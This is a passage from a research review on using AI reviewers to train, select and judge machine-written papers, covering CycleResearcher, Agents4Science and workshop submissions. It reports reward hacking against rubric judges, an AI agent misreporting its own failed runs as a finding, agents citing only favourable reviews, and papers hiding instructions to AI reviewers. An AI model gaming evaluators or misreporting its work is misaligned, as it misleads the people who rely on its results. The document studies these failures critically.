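The researchers first trained CycleReviewer on the human reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 submissions. It simulates several reviewers, from the harshest to the most favourable, and averages their scores. On other papers from the same year, it matched the conference's decision 74% of the time. Its scores were also closer to the human reviewers' average than an individual reviewer's score was to the average of the others. This is easier than it sounds, because a model can reduce its error by avoiding extreme scores.

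The researchers trained CycleResearcher on 12,696 accepted machine learning papers, so that it could write a full paper from a list of references. Training on the reviewer's scores then repeated three steps:

1. CycleResearcher writes three papers from the same references.
2. CycleReviewer scores them. The highest-scoring paper becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
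3. Training makes text like the preferred paper more likely and text like the rejected one less likely. The updated model then writes the papers for the next round.

For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log *f*(*r*(best) − *r*(worst) − γ) − λ log *p*(best)

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a paper given the references, *r* is the logarithm of that probability divided by the paper's length and multiplied by a constant, and *f*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The first term pushes the model to prefer the better-scored paper by a margin γ. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the preferred text likely in absolute terms. Without it, the model produced repetitive text and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

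The reviewer's scores decide only which paper is "best" and which is "worst", so a pair scored 5.5 and 5.4 counts as much as one scored 7 and 3. If scores had a correlation of 0.4 with quality, as in the earlier example, the preferred paper would be the worse of the two in about three pairs out of ten. Random mistakes of this kind slow training without biasing it in a particular direction, but the model learns systematic mistakes because they are consistent.

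Weng and colleagues openly state that, to save time, they had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results instead of running experiments. The reviewer's score could therefore reward a sensible idea, a good experimental design or plausible-looking numbers, but there were no real results to assess.

Training on the scores raised CycleReviewer's average rating from 5.12 to 5.36, slightly above the 5.24 it gave human preprints. Selection had a much larger effect, raising the average to 7.02 when the system wrote 100 papers and kept the best. Three natural language processing experts then read ten of these best-of-100 papers and ten from The AI Scientist, without being told where they came from.

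| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted human papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| CycleResearcher, no selection | 5.36 | not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

(The human scores for accepted papers come from ICLR 2024 reviews, and the two columns cover different sets of papers.)

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted human papers, while the experts scored them 1.6 points below. The gap is imprecise because it is based on only ten papers and three experts, but it is too large to dismiss. The experts did agree that CycleResearcher's papers were better than The AI Scientist's, though that comparison favours CycleResearcher because its papers were selected as the best of 100.

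The human check doesn't show whether training on the scores improved the papers, because the experts didn't rate any papers the model wrote before that training. Most of the disagreement may come from selection, which raised the score by 1.66 points, while training raised it by 0.24. Later automated reviewers were harsher than the experts. When Nam and colleagues scored six publicly released CycleResearcher papers in 2026, ScholarPeer gave them an average of 1.0 and the Stanford reviewer 2.8.

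### Reinforcement learning on ideas and plans

Much of the later work applies the same principle to research ideas and plans, which take far less work to generate and judge than whole papers. It typically uses reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a frozen copy of the model grades research plans against a rubric, a list of criteria taken from a real paper. The model writing the plans never sees the rubric, so the grader has an advantage even though the two start out identical. The evidence includes a 225-hour study with human experts. *PaperGym* (2026) also uses a frozen copy as the grader, and gives it a reference answer as well. The reward for each plan depends on how it compares with other plans for the same question:

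*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the plan's rubric score. Plans with a positive *A* become more likely. Because of the division, a group of nearly equal plans pushes the model as hard as a group with large differences, even if a single mistaken judgement separates the best from the rest. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits the damage.

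Other developers have tried to make it harder for an output to earn a high score from the judge by accident. *Debate as Reward* (2026) takes its reward from a committee of language models. *IdeaScientist* (2026) withholds the rubric reward entirely when an output fails a validity check, and gives no credit for searching or reading more.

Such checks respond to a known problem. Research reviewed in *RubricArmor* (2026) suggests that models trained with rubric rewards learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while their answers get worse overall. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar result without training, in which an evaluator's scores kept rising as a model revised its output, while the true quality fell. The developers of Jr. AI Scientist, another paper-writing system, warn of the same risk for review scores.

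Basing the reward on what happened to real papers can make it less dependent on a reviewer's taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), the judge learned from citations. Models trained on its verdicts produced better ideas than the original models in 81.5% of comparisons for the larger model and 76.5% for the smaller. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trained its judge on citation data for over 100,000 computer science papers, then tested the generator with a separate procedure that compares the generator's ideas with historical ones on the same research goal.

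Citations have an advantage over another model's opinion because they come from outside the loop. But the generator still trains on predicted citations and can exploit errors in the predictions. Citations also favor popular topics, and an idea has none until someone carries it out.

A generator can also keep exploiting the same blind spot in a fixed judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets its reviewers evolve along with the agents that write the papers. For the same amount of search, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 1.78 times as many papers from these writers as from writers that had evolved against a fixed reviewer. The panel was only partly held out, because at least one of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, in a version made harsher on machine-written text.

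## AI and human judgements of the same machine-written papers

Two automated reviewers can share a bias, so human judgements of the same machine-written papers are a better check. The few studies that have collected them seem to disagree. In one, an AI reviewer scored papers more than two points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale. In another, an AI reviewer rejected every draft of two papers that experts also rejected. The studies used different models and instructions, but the papers also differed in quality and in whether the AI score had already helped shape or select them.

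### Fifteen papers from Agent Laboratory

Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues audited, has an automated reviewer that scores drafts while the system edits them. Its developers adapted the reviewer from The AI Scientist, where it had roughly matched human accuracy on human-written papers. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) compares automated and human scores on papers that the system wrote.

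The system wrote 15 papers without human help, one for each combination of five research questions and three OpenAI models. One question was whether word order affects how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Ten volunteer PhD students each reviewed three randomly assigned papers, so each paper received two human reviews on average. The students and the automated reviewer used the same NeurIPS-style criteria.

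| Criterion | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Soundness (1–4) | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Presentation (1–4) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Contribution (1–4) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Overall (1–10) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024 had an average score of 5.85. The automated reviewer scored the machine-written papers slightly above that average, while the students scored them about two points below it.

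The gap was largest for clarity out of the six criteria. Bugs in the code can't explain this, because clarity is a property of the text, which the automated reviewer could read as well as the students. The automated reviewer praised the "comprehensive experimental design" of a paper on the word-order question, gave it a 7 and accepted it. The students rated the experiments in o1-mini's paper on that question 2.5 out of 5.

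The automated scores also ranked the three models in the opposite order to the human scores. GPT-4o's papers had the highest automated average (6.2) and the lowest human average (3.5), while o1-preview's had the lowest automated average (5.9) and the highest human average (4.0). With five papers per model, chance could easily produce differences this small. Lowering every automated score by 2.3 points would make the overall automated average match the human one, but the ranking of the models would stay the same.

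The students probably knew that a machine had written the papers, since the survey also included a question about how useful a tool that produced such reports would be. That may have lowered their scores, but probably not by much, because the experts in the CycleResearcher study, who did not know where the papers came from, gave papers from The AI Scientist a similar average of 3.6.

### Three AI reviewers at Agents4Science

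Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author and used AI reviewers for the first round of judging. Its organizers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). They received 315 submissions and discarded 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the other 253 and scored them from 1 to 6.

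The 79 papers with an average score of 4.0 or higher went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers. People had contributed to many of the submissions. The authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to manuscript, for only 23.3% of them.

The organizers had calibrated the AI reviewers on anonymized papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025, rewriting the instructions to raise the correlation between AI and human scores. Correlation doesn't depend on how lenient a reviewer is overall, and the three models still differed widely in leniency afterward, even with identical instructions.

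| Model | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Because the cut-off was fixed at 4.0, the choice of models affected how many papers passed. Replacing Gemini with a second reviewer as strict as GPT-5 would have lowered the average panel score by about 0.64 points. The organizers could have avoided this by comparing each model's scores with its average, or by passing a fixed share of the papers.

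The models agreed somewhat on which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs. The comparison with the experts is harder to interpret because it covers only papers that the AI panel had already rated highly, and nobody knows how many of the 174 papers it rejected were good.

Bianchi and colleagues don't report the experts' average score, but we can estimate it roughly from Gemini's distance from the experts. The highest score Gemini could give was 6. If it scored nearly all the papers above the expert, as its average suggests, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, on papers for which the AI panel's average was at least 4.0.

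That gap doesn't prove that the panel was lenient, because papers chosen for high scores tend to do worse with any new reviewer. The same effect may have made GPT-5 look better than it is. Among such papers, a harsh reviewer's scores can be closest to the experts' even if it is no better at telling good papers from bad ones.

An average distance of 0.91 on a six-point scale is also less impressive than it looks. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, a program that gave every paper the experts' average score would have been off by about 0.9 points on average.

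The models' reviews were useful in places. All three models flagged that one paper was inconsistent about which gene was its most important biomarker, and one model flagged a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. But Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the favourable results.

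The organizers also checked references separately, using a program that searched the web for the title of each cited work and flagged the reference if it found no match. It flagged nothing in 111 papers (44%) and at least one reference in each of the others. A flagged reference could be real but have a misspelt title, and an unflagged one may still be cited for something the work doesn't contain. But a system that revises its papers to please a reviewer can't pass this check just by improving the prose. A second program found hidden instructions to the AI reviewers in two papers, and the conference accepted neither.

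### Two papers graded by experts on the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports the most thorough human grading, though of only two papers. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of a NeurIPS 2026 submission and asked authors of the original paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The graders had spent months on the question, and the agent could not look up their answer because the original paper was not yet public.

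One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives an unexpected kind of data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing credit. On a scale from 1 to 6, the experts gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) and the tabular-data paper a 1 (strong reject).

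During the work, the agents could request a self-review from a subagent that saw only the PDF and the NeurIPS review form. They could also send drafts to three outside tools, which were the Stanford and CMU reviewers and the commercial service refine.ink. In fifteen rounds of revision, the self-review never recommended acceptance. The Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviews were far less favourable. A rerun of the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also ended in rejections.

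The self-reviews raised many of the experts' main objections. Both the expert on personas and the self-review objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested. In the tabular-data project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both the expert and the self-review objected to that generalization.

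The self-review listed these objections among many small ones, though, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach, even with more than half of their model budget unspent. The caveats may also have made the papers harder to read. One expert found the personas paper so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had found.

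The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. However, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the experts' objections were specific and the self-reviews raised many of the same ones.

### Whether the rejections make a good training signal

The case studies describe a possible generator-verifier gap, meaning the models can judge research better than they can produce it. The agents could not write an acceptable paper, but the AI reviewers recognized that their drafts fell short. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agents might improve quickly.

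The main weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To reward good research, a reviewer must also accept good papers, and the case studies include none to test this.

They also provide little evidence about the false positive rate. The fifteen rounds involved successive drafts of two papers, and a reviewer that detects a fatal flaw in one draft will probably detect it in the next. Even a reviewer with the Automated Reviewer's false positive rate of 0.52 would reject both of two bad papers 23% of the time, and these two papers were unusually clear rejections.

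The reviewer may have rejected the papers for reasons other than quality. Both agents ended up with negative results, and *LLM-REVal* found that AI reviewers gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts. But machine-written papers showed the opposite pattern, so this explanation is only a possibility.

Even a correct rejection may give a model no training signal, because group-based rewards like those in *PaperGym* reinforce nothing when every draft in a group gets the same score. In the tabular-data project, the AI reviewers gave ten "weak rejects" in a row. Either the drafts did not improve, or the verdicts were too coarse to reflect the improvement.

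A numerical score could solve that problem, but only if it gave serious flaws more weight than small ones. Even a complete list of criticisms can lead to a misleading score. If an agent gains as much by relabelling a figure as by replacing a hand-picked dataset, training will favour relabelling, because it is easier. Developers could test the weighting by repairing one flaw at a time in a rejected paper and checking which repairs raise the score most.

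Some of the evidence is encouraging. The agents repeatedly revised their papers in response to the reviews, and the self-review still did not accept them, so adding caveats was not enough to get them accepted. This is a harder test of the reviewer than judging a finished paper once. Reinforcement learning would put far more pressure on the reviewer, because it would change the model itself to produce whatever the reviewer rewards.

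The same design could also test the reviewer directly. Researchers could give it the human paper and the agent's paper on the same question, unlabelled, and ask which is better. Two pairs are too few, because random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. With ten pairs, guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time.

### Preference for machine-written work

Another concern is self-preference, in which a model rates its own output above equally good or better work by others. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* cites earlier research in which language models gave their own text higher ratings. One possible cause is that a model overlooks its own mistakes. The research organization Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades the output by the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in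 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met those standards.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer that runs on the same model may miss the error and therefore overrate the report, even without recognizing the work as its own.

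More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce self-preference, and could make it worse, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues.

In the case studies, though, self-preference was not strong enough for the agent's own reviewer to accept either paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also found little sign of self-preference. People may even be harsher than outsiders on papers they helped produce. Researchers who guided Agent Laboratory rated the resulting papers 4.13 out of 10 on average, while outside reviewers gave the same papers 4.38.

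AI reviewers can also give higher scores to machine-written papers regardless of which model wrote them. *LLM-REVal* matched 100 human ICLR papers with 100 machine-written papers on the same topics. Its AI reviewer scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human one higher in 26%. DeepSeek models wrote the machine-written papers and did the reviewing, but the pattern remained when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 were the reviewers.

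The average scores were only 0.28 points apart, 6.21 for machine-written papers and 5.94 for human-written ones. Because the acceptance threshold was 6, this gap was enough to give acceptance rates of 78% for the machine-written papers and 49% for the human-written ones. A slight preference can change many decisions when most scores are close to the threshold.

In the 15 pairs where the AI reviewer scored the machine-written paper furthest above the human one, human judges chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. If two people judged each pair, that is 17 judgements against 10, a margin that chance could easily produce. This is weak evidence that people preferred the human papers, but good evidence that they disagreed with the AI reviewer. The disagreement is probably smaller in pairs with smaller score gaps, because the AI reviewer's errors are likely to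 be largest where the gaps are largest.

To save time, the researchers in this test also had a model predict the results in the machine-written papers instead of running real experiments, much as in the CycleResearcher study. Writing style explains part of the reviewer's preference. When a language model reworded 40% of a set of human papers without changing their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

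Reviews from real conferences suggest another explanation. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to estimate where authors and reviewers had used language models. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.25 points for papers without detected AI help and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers.

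This apparent favouritism disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviewers were more generous to all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. The study concerns people who used AI to write, and few of the papers would count as machine-written. Still, its result suggests that simpler comparisons could mislead, because an AI reviewer that overrates poor machine-written papers might overrate poor human papers just as much.

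Like general leniency, an equal preference for all of one system's papers affects which of them pass a fixed acceptance threshold but not which one ranks highest. The preference also distorts comparisons with human papers or with papers from systems that run on other models. A reviewer from a different developer may avoid self-preference, but *LLM-REVal* suggests that it could still prefer machine-written prose.

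### Why the studies disagree about leniency

The disagreement is partly a matter of wording. The self-reviews in the case studies mostly returned a "weak reject", which would be a 3 on the experts' six-point scale, while the experts' scores averaged 1.5. That gap is 30% of the scale's range. The gap for Agent Laboratory, 2.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, is about 26%. By this rough measure, the AI reviewers were about equally lenient in both studies, but their average score reached the range of accepted papers only in Agent Laboratory.

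Leniency also depends on how good the papers are. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that AI reviewers overrated weaker papers but came closer to human scores on papers that people rated 7 or higher. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found that ratings in reviews written entirely by AI fell in such a narrow range that they hardly separated good papers from bad ones.

An automated reviewer might agree with people about papers they rate 6, but take off only 0.3 points for each further point that people take off. It would give 5.3 to a paper that people rate 3.8, making it 1.5 points more lenient than people even if it had no preference for machine-written text. The same reviewer would look well calibrated on accepted conference papers. Most papers from AI scientist systems have been weak by conference standards, so they fall in the range where this kind of reviewer is least accurate.

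Teo and colleagues found that the review template also strongly affects how well an AI reviewer's scores match human ones, even when two reviewers use the same NeurIPS scoring rubric. One system they tested, AgentReview, mostly gave scores between 4 and 6, and they suspect that its instructions discourage high scores. The *LLM-REVal* reviewer is built on AgentReview, which may be why its average scores for human-written and machine-written papers were so close.

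Studies also differ in what they count as agreement. *MLR-Bench* (2025) had two human experts and an AI judge rate each machine-written paper on the same five criteria. The gap between the AI's scores and the experts' scores was not significantly larger than the gap between the two experts' scores. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI judge is well aligned with people.

An AI judge could pass this test and still be quite lenient. Suppose each expert's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Two experts would then differ by 1.7 points on average. An AI judge with no random error could score every paper 1.4 points too high and still differ from an expert by only about 1.7 points on average. The average signed difference (human score minus AI score) would reveal the leniency.

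Finally, the AI score had often helped produce or select the papers before people saw them. Agent Laboratory had edited its drafts to raise an automated score, and Agents4Science sent experts only the papers that its AI panel rated highly. In the CycleResearcher study, the reviewer's average for papers from The AI Scientist, which it had not selected, was only 0.7 points above the experts'. The gap was 2.2 points for papers from CycleResearcher, which the reviewer had helped to train and whose papers it had picked as the best of 100. Goodhart's law predicts a difference in this direction, but the two sets came from different systems, so selection and training may not explain all of it.

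To separate these effects, researchers would need human scores for both the papers that a system's reviewer picked and a random sample of everything the system wrote. The random sample would show how lenient the reviewer is on the system's ordinary output, and the picked papers would show how much selection adds. Including some strong, anonymized human papers would also help, because a merely harsh reviewer would reject those too.

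## Machine-written papers submitted to conferences

Some developers have submitted their systems' papers to conferences, where human reviewers scored them in ordinary peer review alongside papers written by people, and a few were accepted. But people seem to have chosen which papers to submit, so the results provide little evidence of how well an automated reviewer would have chosen.

### The ICLR workshop experiment

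Lu and colleagues ran the best-documented of these experiments at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better," an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limits of deep learning that welcomes negative results. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organizers consented, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. The team submitted to no other venue.

The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated. The AI Scientist had written three of the submissions. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team talked to the organizers and settled on three to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The team agreed in advance to withdraw all three after review, whatever their scores, because researchers had not yet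 decided whether such papers belonged in the same venues as human work.

All three papers came from the template-free version of the system, which received the workshop's theme as its topic. One tested compositional regularization, a penalty added during training to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. It reported that the penalty brought no improvement on arithmetic problems and sometimes did harm. Another paper examined how wrong labels affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the third dealt with detecting crop pests.

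The reviewers gave the regularization paper scores of 6, 7 and 6. On the workshop's form, a 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 7 means a good paper. The average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions at a workshop that accepted 70%. The other two papers did not score high enough to be accepted. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the regularization paper, but they did no meta-review because it was withdrawn. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organizers could in theory still have rejected it.

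Lu and colleagues reprint two of the reviews, both of which recommend acceptance but ask for broader experiments. The reviewer who gave the 7 was fairly confident. One who gave a 6 chose a confidence level of 2, which is defined as quite likely not having understood central parts of the paper.

The developers judged the three papers more strictly, reviewing them as if for ICLR's main track. They concluded that none met its standard, though one was good enough for a workshop. When they examined that paper's code, they also found a fault in its test data.

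One success in three attempts is very little evidence of how often the system can write an acceptable paper. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 1% to 91%. The system may rarely write an acceptable paper, or its papers may be as good as the average submission, since three papers with a 70% chance of acceptance each would produce at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

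In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who took no part in the study, said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions.

The choice of workshop probably helped, because its subject was ideas that fail when tested. Many of a system's ideas will fail, and at most venues that counts against a paper. Sakana AI defends the choice by arguing that science needs more places to publish negative results. This is reasonable, but a score of 6.33 at this workshop doesn't predict a similar score elsewhere.

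### Who chose the three papers

At every stage, people decided what went forward, but no one edited the papers. Lu and colleagues report that the team first picked ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could plausibly carry out. It then discarded experiments whose code produced errors or whose design did not match the hypothesis. Finally, it checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and excess length.

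| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong labels and confidence | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

In total, the team picked 3 of 161 ideas and 3 of 37 drafts. The paper that did well was one of 24 drafts.

The published criteria for choosing submissions are fit with the topic, working code and correct formatting. Sakana AI says that the team submitted what it considered the top three papers, taking quality and diversity into account, which suggests a broader judgement. According to the author contributions in *Nature*, several people read many of the generated papers to select the submissions.

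People also influenced the pest paper before the system wrote it. They changed the prompt to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and chose several real-world datasets from Kaggle. They then picked the one idea out of 136 that suited the pest dataset.

Humans selected the papers, so the experiment doesn't test the Automated Reviewer as a filter. The selectors also checked whether the code carried out the experiment described in the paper, which the Automated Reviewer can't check.

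The team ran the Automated Reviewer on the three submitted papers. With its usual prompt, which describes a prestigious conference, the reviewer rated all three below the bar. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop, the reviewer rated one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers preferred. This agreement is weak evidence, because a random pick would match the human choice a third of the time. It is weaker still if the team adapted the prompt after seeing the human scores, because a developer can adjust a prompt until the right number of papers pass.

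The verdicts under the usual prompt matter more for a system that filters its own papers. If The AI Scientist had submitted only the papers its reviewer accepted under that prompt, it would have submitted none of the three, not even the one that human reviewers liked. Ranking the papers by score could have avoided this, but the system would still need a way to decide how many were worth submitting.

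### Did the filtering change only the cost?

Lu and colleagues reply that the filtering saved money but did not affect the papers, since without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. They are right about authorship, because choosing a draft doesn't improve it. The experiment shows that in early 2025 a system could write, without human editing, a paper that workshop reviewers would recommend.

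The reply is less convincing about what the system could do without people, because someone would still have had to find those three papers among the others. The ideas that the team chose went through an average of ten experimental attempts each, so doing the same for all 161 ideas would have taken about 1,610 attempts. Jeff Clune, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that a paper cost around $140. At that price, 1,610 papers would cost about $225,000, although the real figure would be lower because many attempts would fail early.

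Reading the papers could be a bigger obstacle than paying for them. If 1,000 of the attempts produced a paper and a person spent one hour on each, picking the best three would take 25 working weeks. An automated reviewer could read them all in a day, but if it made errors at the same rate as on ICLR 2025 papers, it would pass about half of the bad ones, leaving around 500 to sort through. The developers could instead submit all 1,000, but these would far outnumber the workshop's 40 other papers and leave the filtering to its volunteer reviewers.

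Besides saving computing costs, the human selectors made the choices for which an autonomous system would need a reliable automated reviewer. The experiment doesn't show how the system would have performed with its own reviewer choosing the papers. The success rate of one in three applies only to the papers that people picked. For the full set of 37 drafts, the experiment shows only that at least one was good enough.

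### Carl's short papers

The startup Autoscience Institute announced its acceptances at ICLR 2025 before Sakana AI announced its own. ICLR workshops accepted three of the four papers that Autoscience's system, Carl, had produced. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), the amount of human input varied between papers, and the reviewers did not know that an AI had written them. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reported that the acceptances were in the Tiny Papers track, for very short papers, and that human involvement was minimal.

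In a less flattering account, Lu and colleagues report that people wrote the related work section and edited several other sections by hand. They also report that the reviewers' average score for each of Carl's papers was a recommendation to reject. Sakana AI adds that the track aims to be inclusive and accepted the papers anyway.

Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, reports Autoscience's objections to Sakana AI's result. The company says that Carl had a higher success rate, that Carl's papers went through a meta-review, and that Carl did not depend on a workshop for negative results.

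The two companies are competitors, and each prefers the comparison that favours it. The difference in success rates would mean little even if the venues were equally demanding, because if all seven papers had the same chance of success, the split of four successes would favour Carl at least this much 37% of the time.

Carl's papers were accepted without passing scores. The AI Scientist has no acceptances, but one of its papers received a passing score. Review scores are probably better evidence of quality than acceptance, because an inclusive track may accept papers that its own reviewers would turn down. This favours The AI Scientist, though the evidence is only one paper.

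An improved version of Carl later wrote a full-length paper that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted. The paper built on an idea from the earlier submissions and reported that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal state, could predict with 93.1% accuracy whether the model would refuse a request. Autoscience says that people edited only the citations and formatting. If so, this is a stronger result than the short papers, but Buntz does not report how many full-length papers the company submitted or what scores this one received.

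Eliot Cowan, the founder of Autoscience, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. Its submissions may therefore have come from a larger pool, as Sakana AI's did. Cowan also said he had not yet seen a fully automated peer review system he trusted.

### Zochi at a main conference

Intology, another startup, had papers from its system Zochi accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops and then one at the main conference of ACL 2025, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main conference was much harder to get into than the workshops. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%, and another 1,392 for a secondary publication called Findings.

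Intology reported, in an announcement reposted on LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, that the paper's meta-review score of 4 placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions. This is the most favorable human assessment of any paper described here.

People contributed considerably to these papers, however. Lu and colleagues note that people steered the experiments and made the figures for the earlier workshop papers. For the ACL paper, Intology says that people supplied only the research area, new ways to jailbreak language models (get them to break their safety rules), and that Zochi did the research and wrote the text. People then made the figures, formatted the citations, fixed small errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the rebuttal to the reviews without using Zochi.

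The human checking and the rebuttal matter more than the figures. The paper's code had passed a human audit before the ACL reviewers saw the paper, and the rebuttal may have raised their scores before the meta-review. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi can produce strong research when people check it, but it doesn't support the announcement's claim that the system passed peer review "independently".

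Intology also chose what to submit. It sent ACL a single paper because it considered that contribution valuable enough, and the announcement doesn't give the number of papers Zochi had written. An ICLR workshop had already reviewed and accepted an earlier version, after which Zochi improved the method and ran more experiments. Human reviewers had in effect screened the idea before ACL's reviewers saw it, which is a signal few automated filters could match.

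Neither the ACL announcement nor Buntz's article on Carl includes an automated score for any of the papers, so readers can't compare the human reviewers' verdicts with an automated reviewer's.

### Later submissions and missing rejections

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a case that involved even more human work. Its system helped the developers extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The developers thoroughly checked and edited one paper, then submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a main conference talk. They stress that human researchers produced the paper with the system as a tool and remain responsible for its claims.

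Other developers have submitted machine-written papers to venues designed for them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes submitting a paper to Agents4Science, the conference that Bianchi and colleagues organized for AI authors, to get feedback from its AI reviewers.

| System and venue | Submitted | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, ICLR 2025 workshop | 3 | 1 above the bar, all withdrawn | Selected ideas, experiments and drafts |
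| Carl, ICLR 2025 short papers | 4 | 3 accepted | Wrote related work, edited text |
| Zochi, ACL 2025 main conference | 1 | 1 accepted | Chose the paper, checked results, made figures, wrote the rebuttal |
| The Agentic Scientist, ALIFE 2026 | 1 | 1 accepted | Did the research with the system, checked and edited the paper |

The table shows six successes in nine submissions, but this is not an acceptance rate for machine-written papers, because the venues and the human contributions differ too much and developers have little reason to announce a rejection. If 20 teams each sent one paper of average quality for that venue to a conference that accepts 20% of submissions, about four would get in. If only those four teams publicized the outcome, the public record would show four successes in four attempts.

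The ICLR experiment partly avoids this problem because its developers fixed the number of papers in advance and reported all three results. A team could do better by registering, before any reviewer sees a paper, how many papers its system will write, how it will choose among them and where it will submit them.

In most of these cases, the more selective venues received papers with more human involvement. ACL accepted a paper that people had checked and defended, while the papers that no one edited went to a workshop. People did the most work on the newest accepted paper, at ALIFE. The sequence of acceptances therefore doesn't show how fast autonomous systems are improving.

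### Reviewers' time and consent

Conference reviewers are mostly volunteers, and these experiments use their time to test a product. Lu and colleagues asked the organizers for permission, warned the reviewers and let them opt out. According to Undark, Carl's reviewers were not warned. Intology says it submitted only one paper partly to avoid overwhelming the review process, but its announcement mentions no arrangement with ACL or its reviewers.

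The ICLR experiment shows that a test can be blind even when reviewers are asked for consent, though asking can affect the scores. Reviewers who know that some papers are machine-written may look harder for faults. Those who object to such papers can leave, and the ones who stay may be more sympathetic. The first effect would lower scores and the second would raise them, but three papers are too few to tell which was larger.

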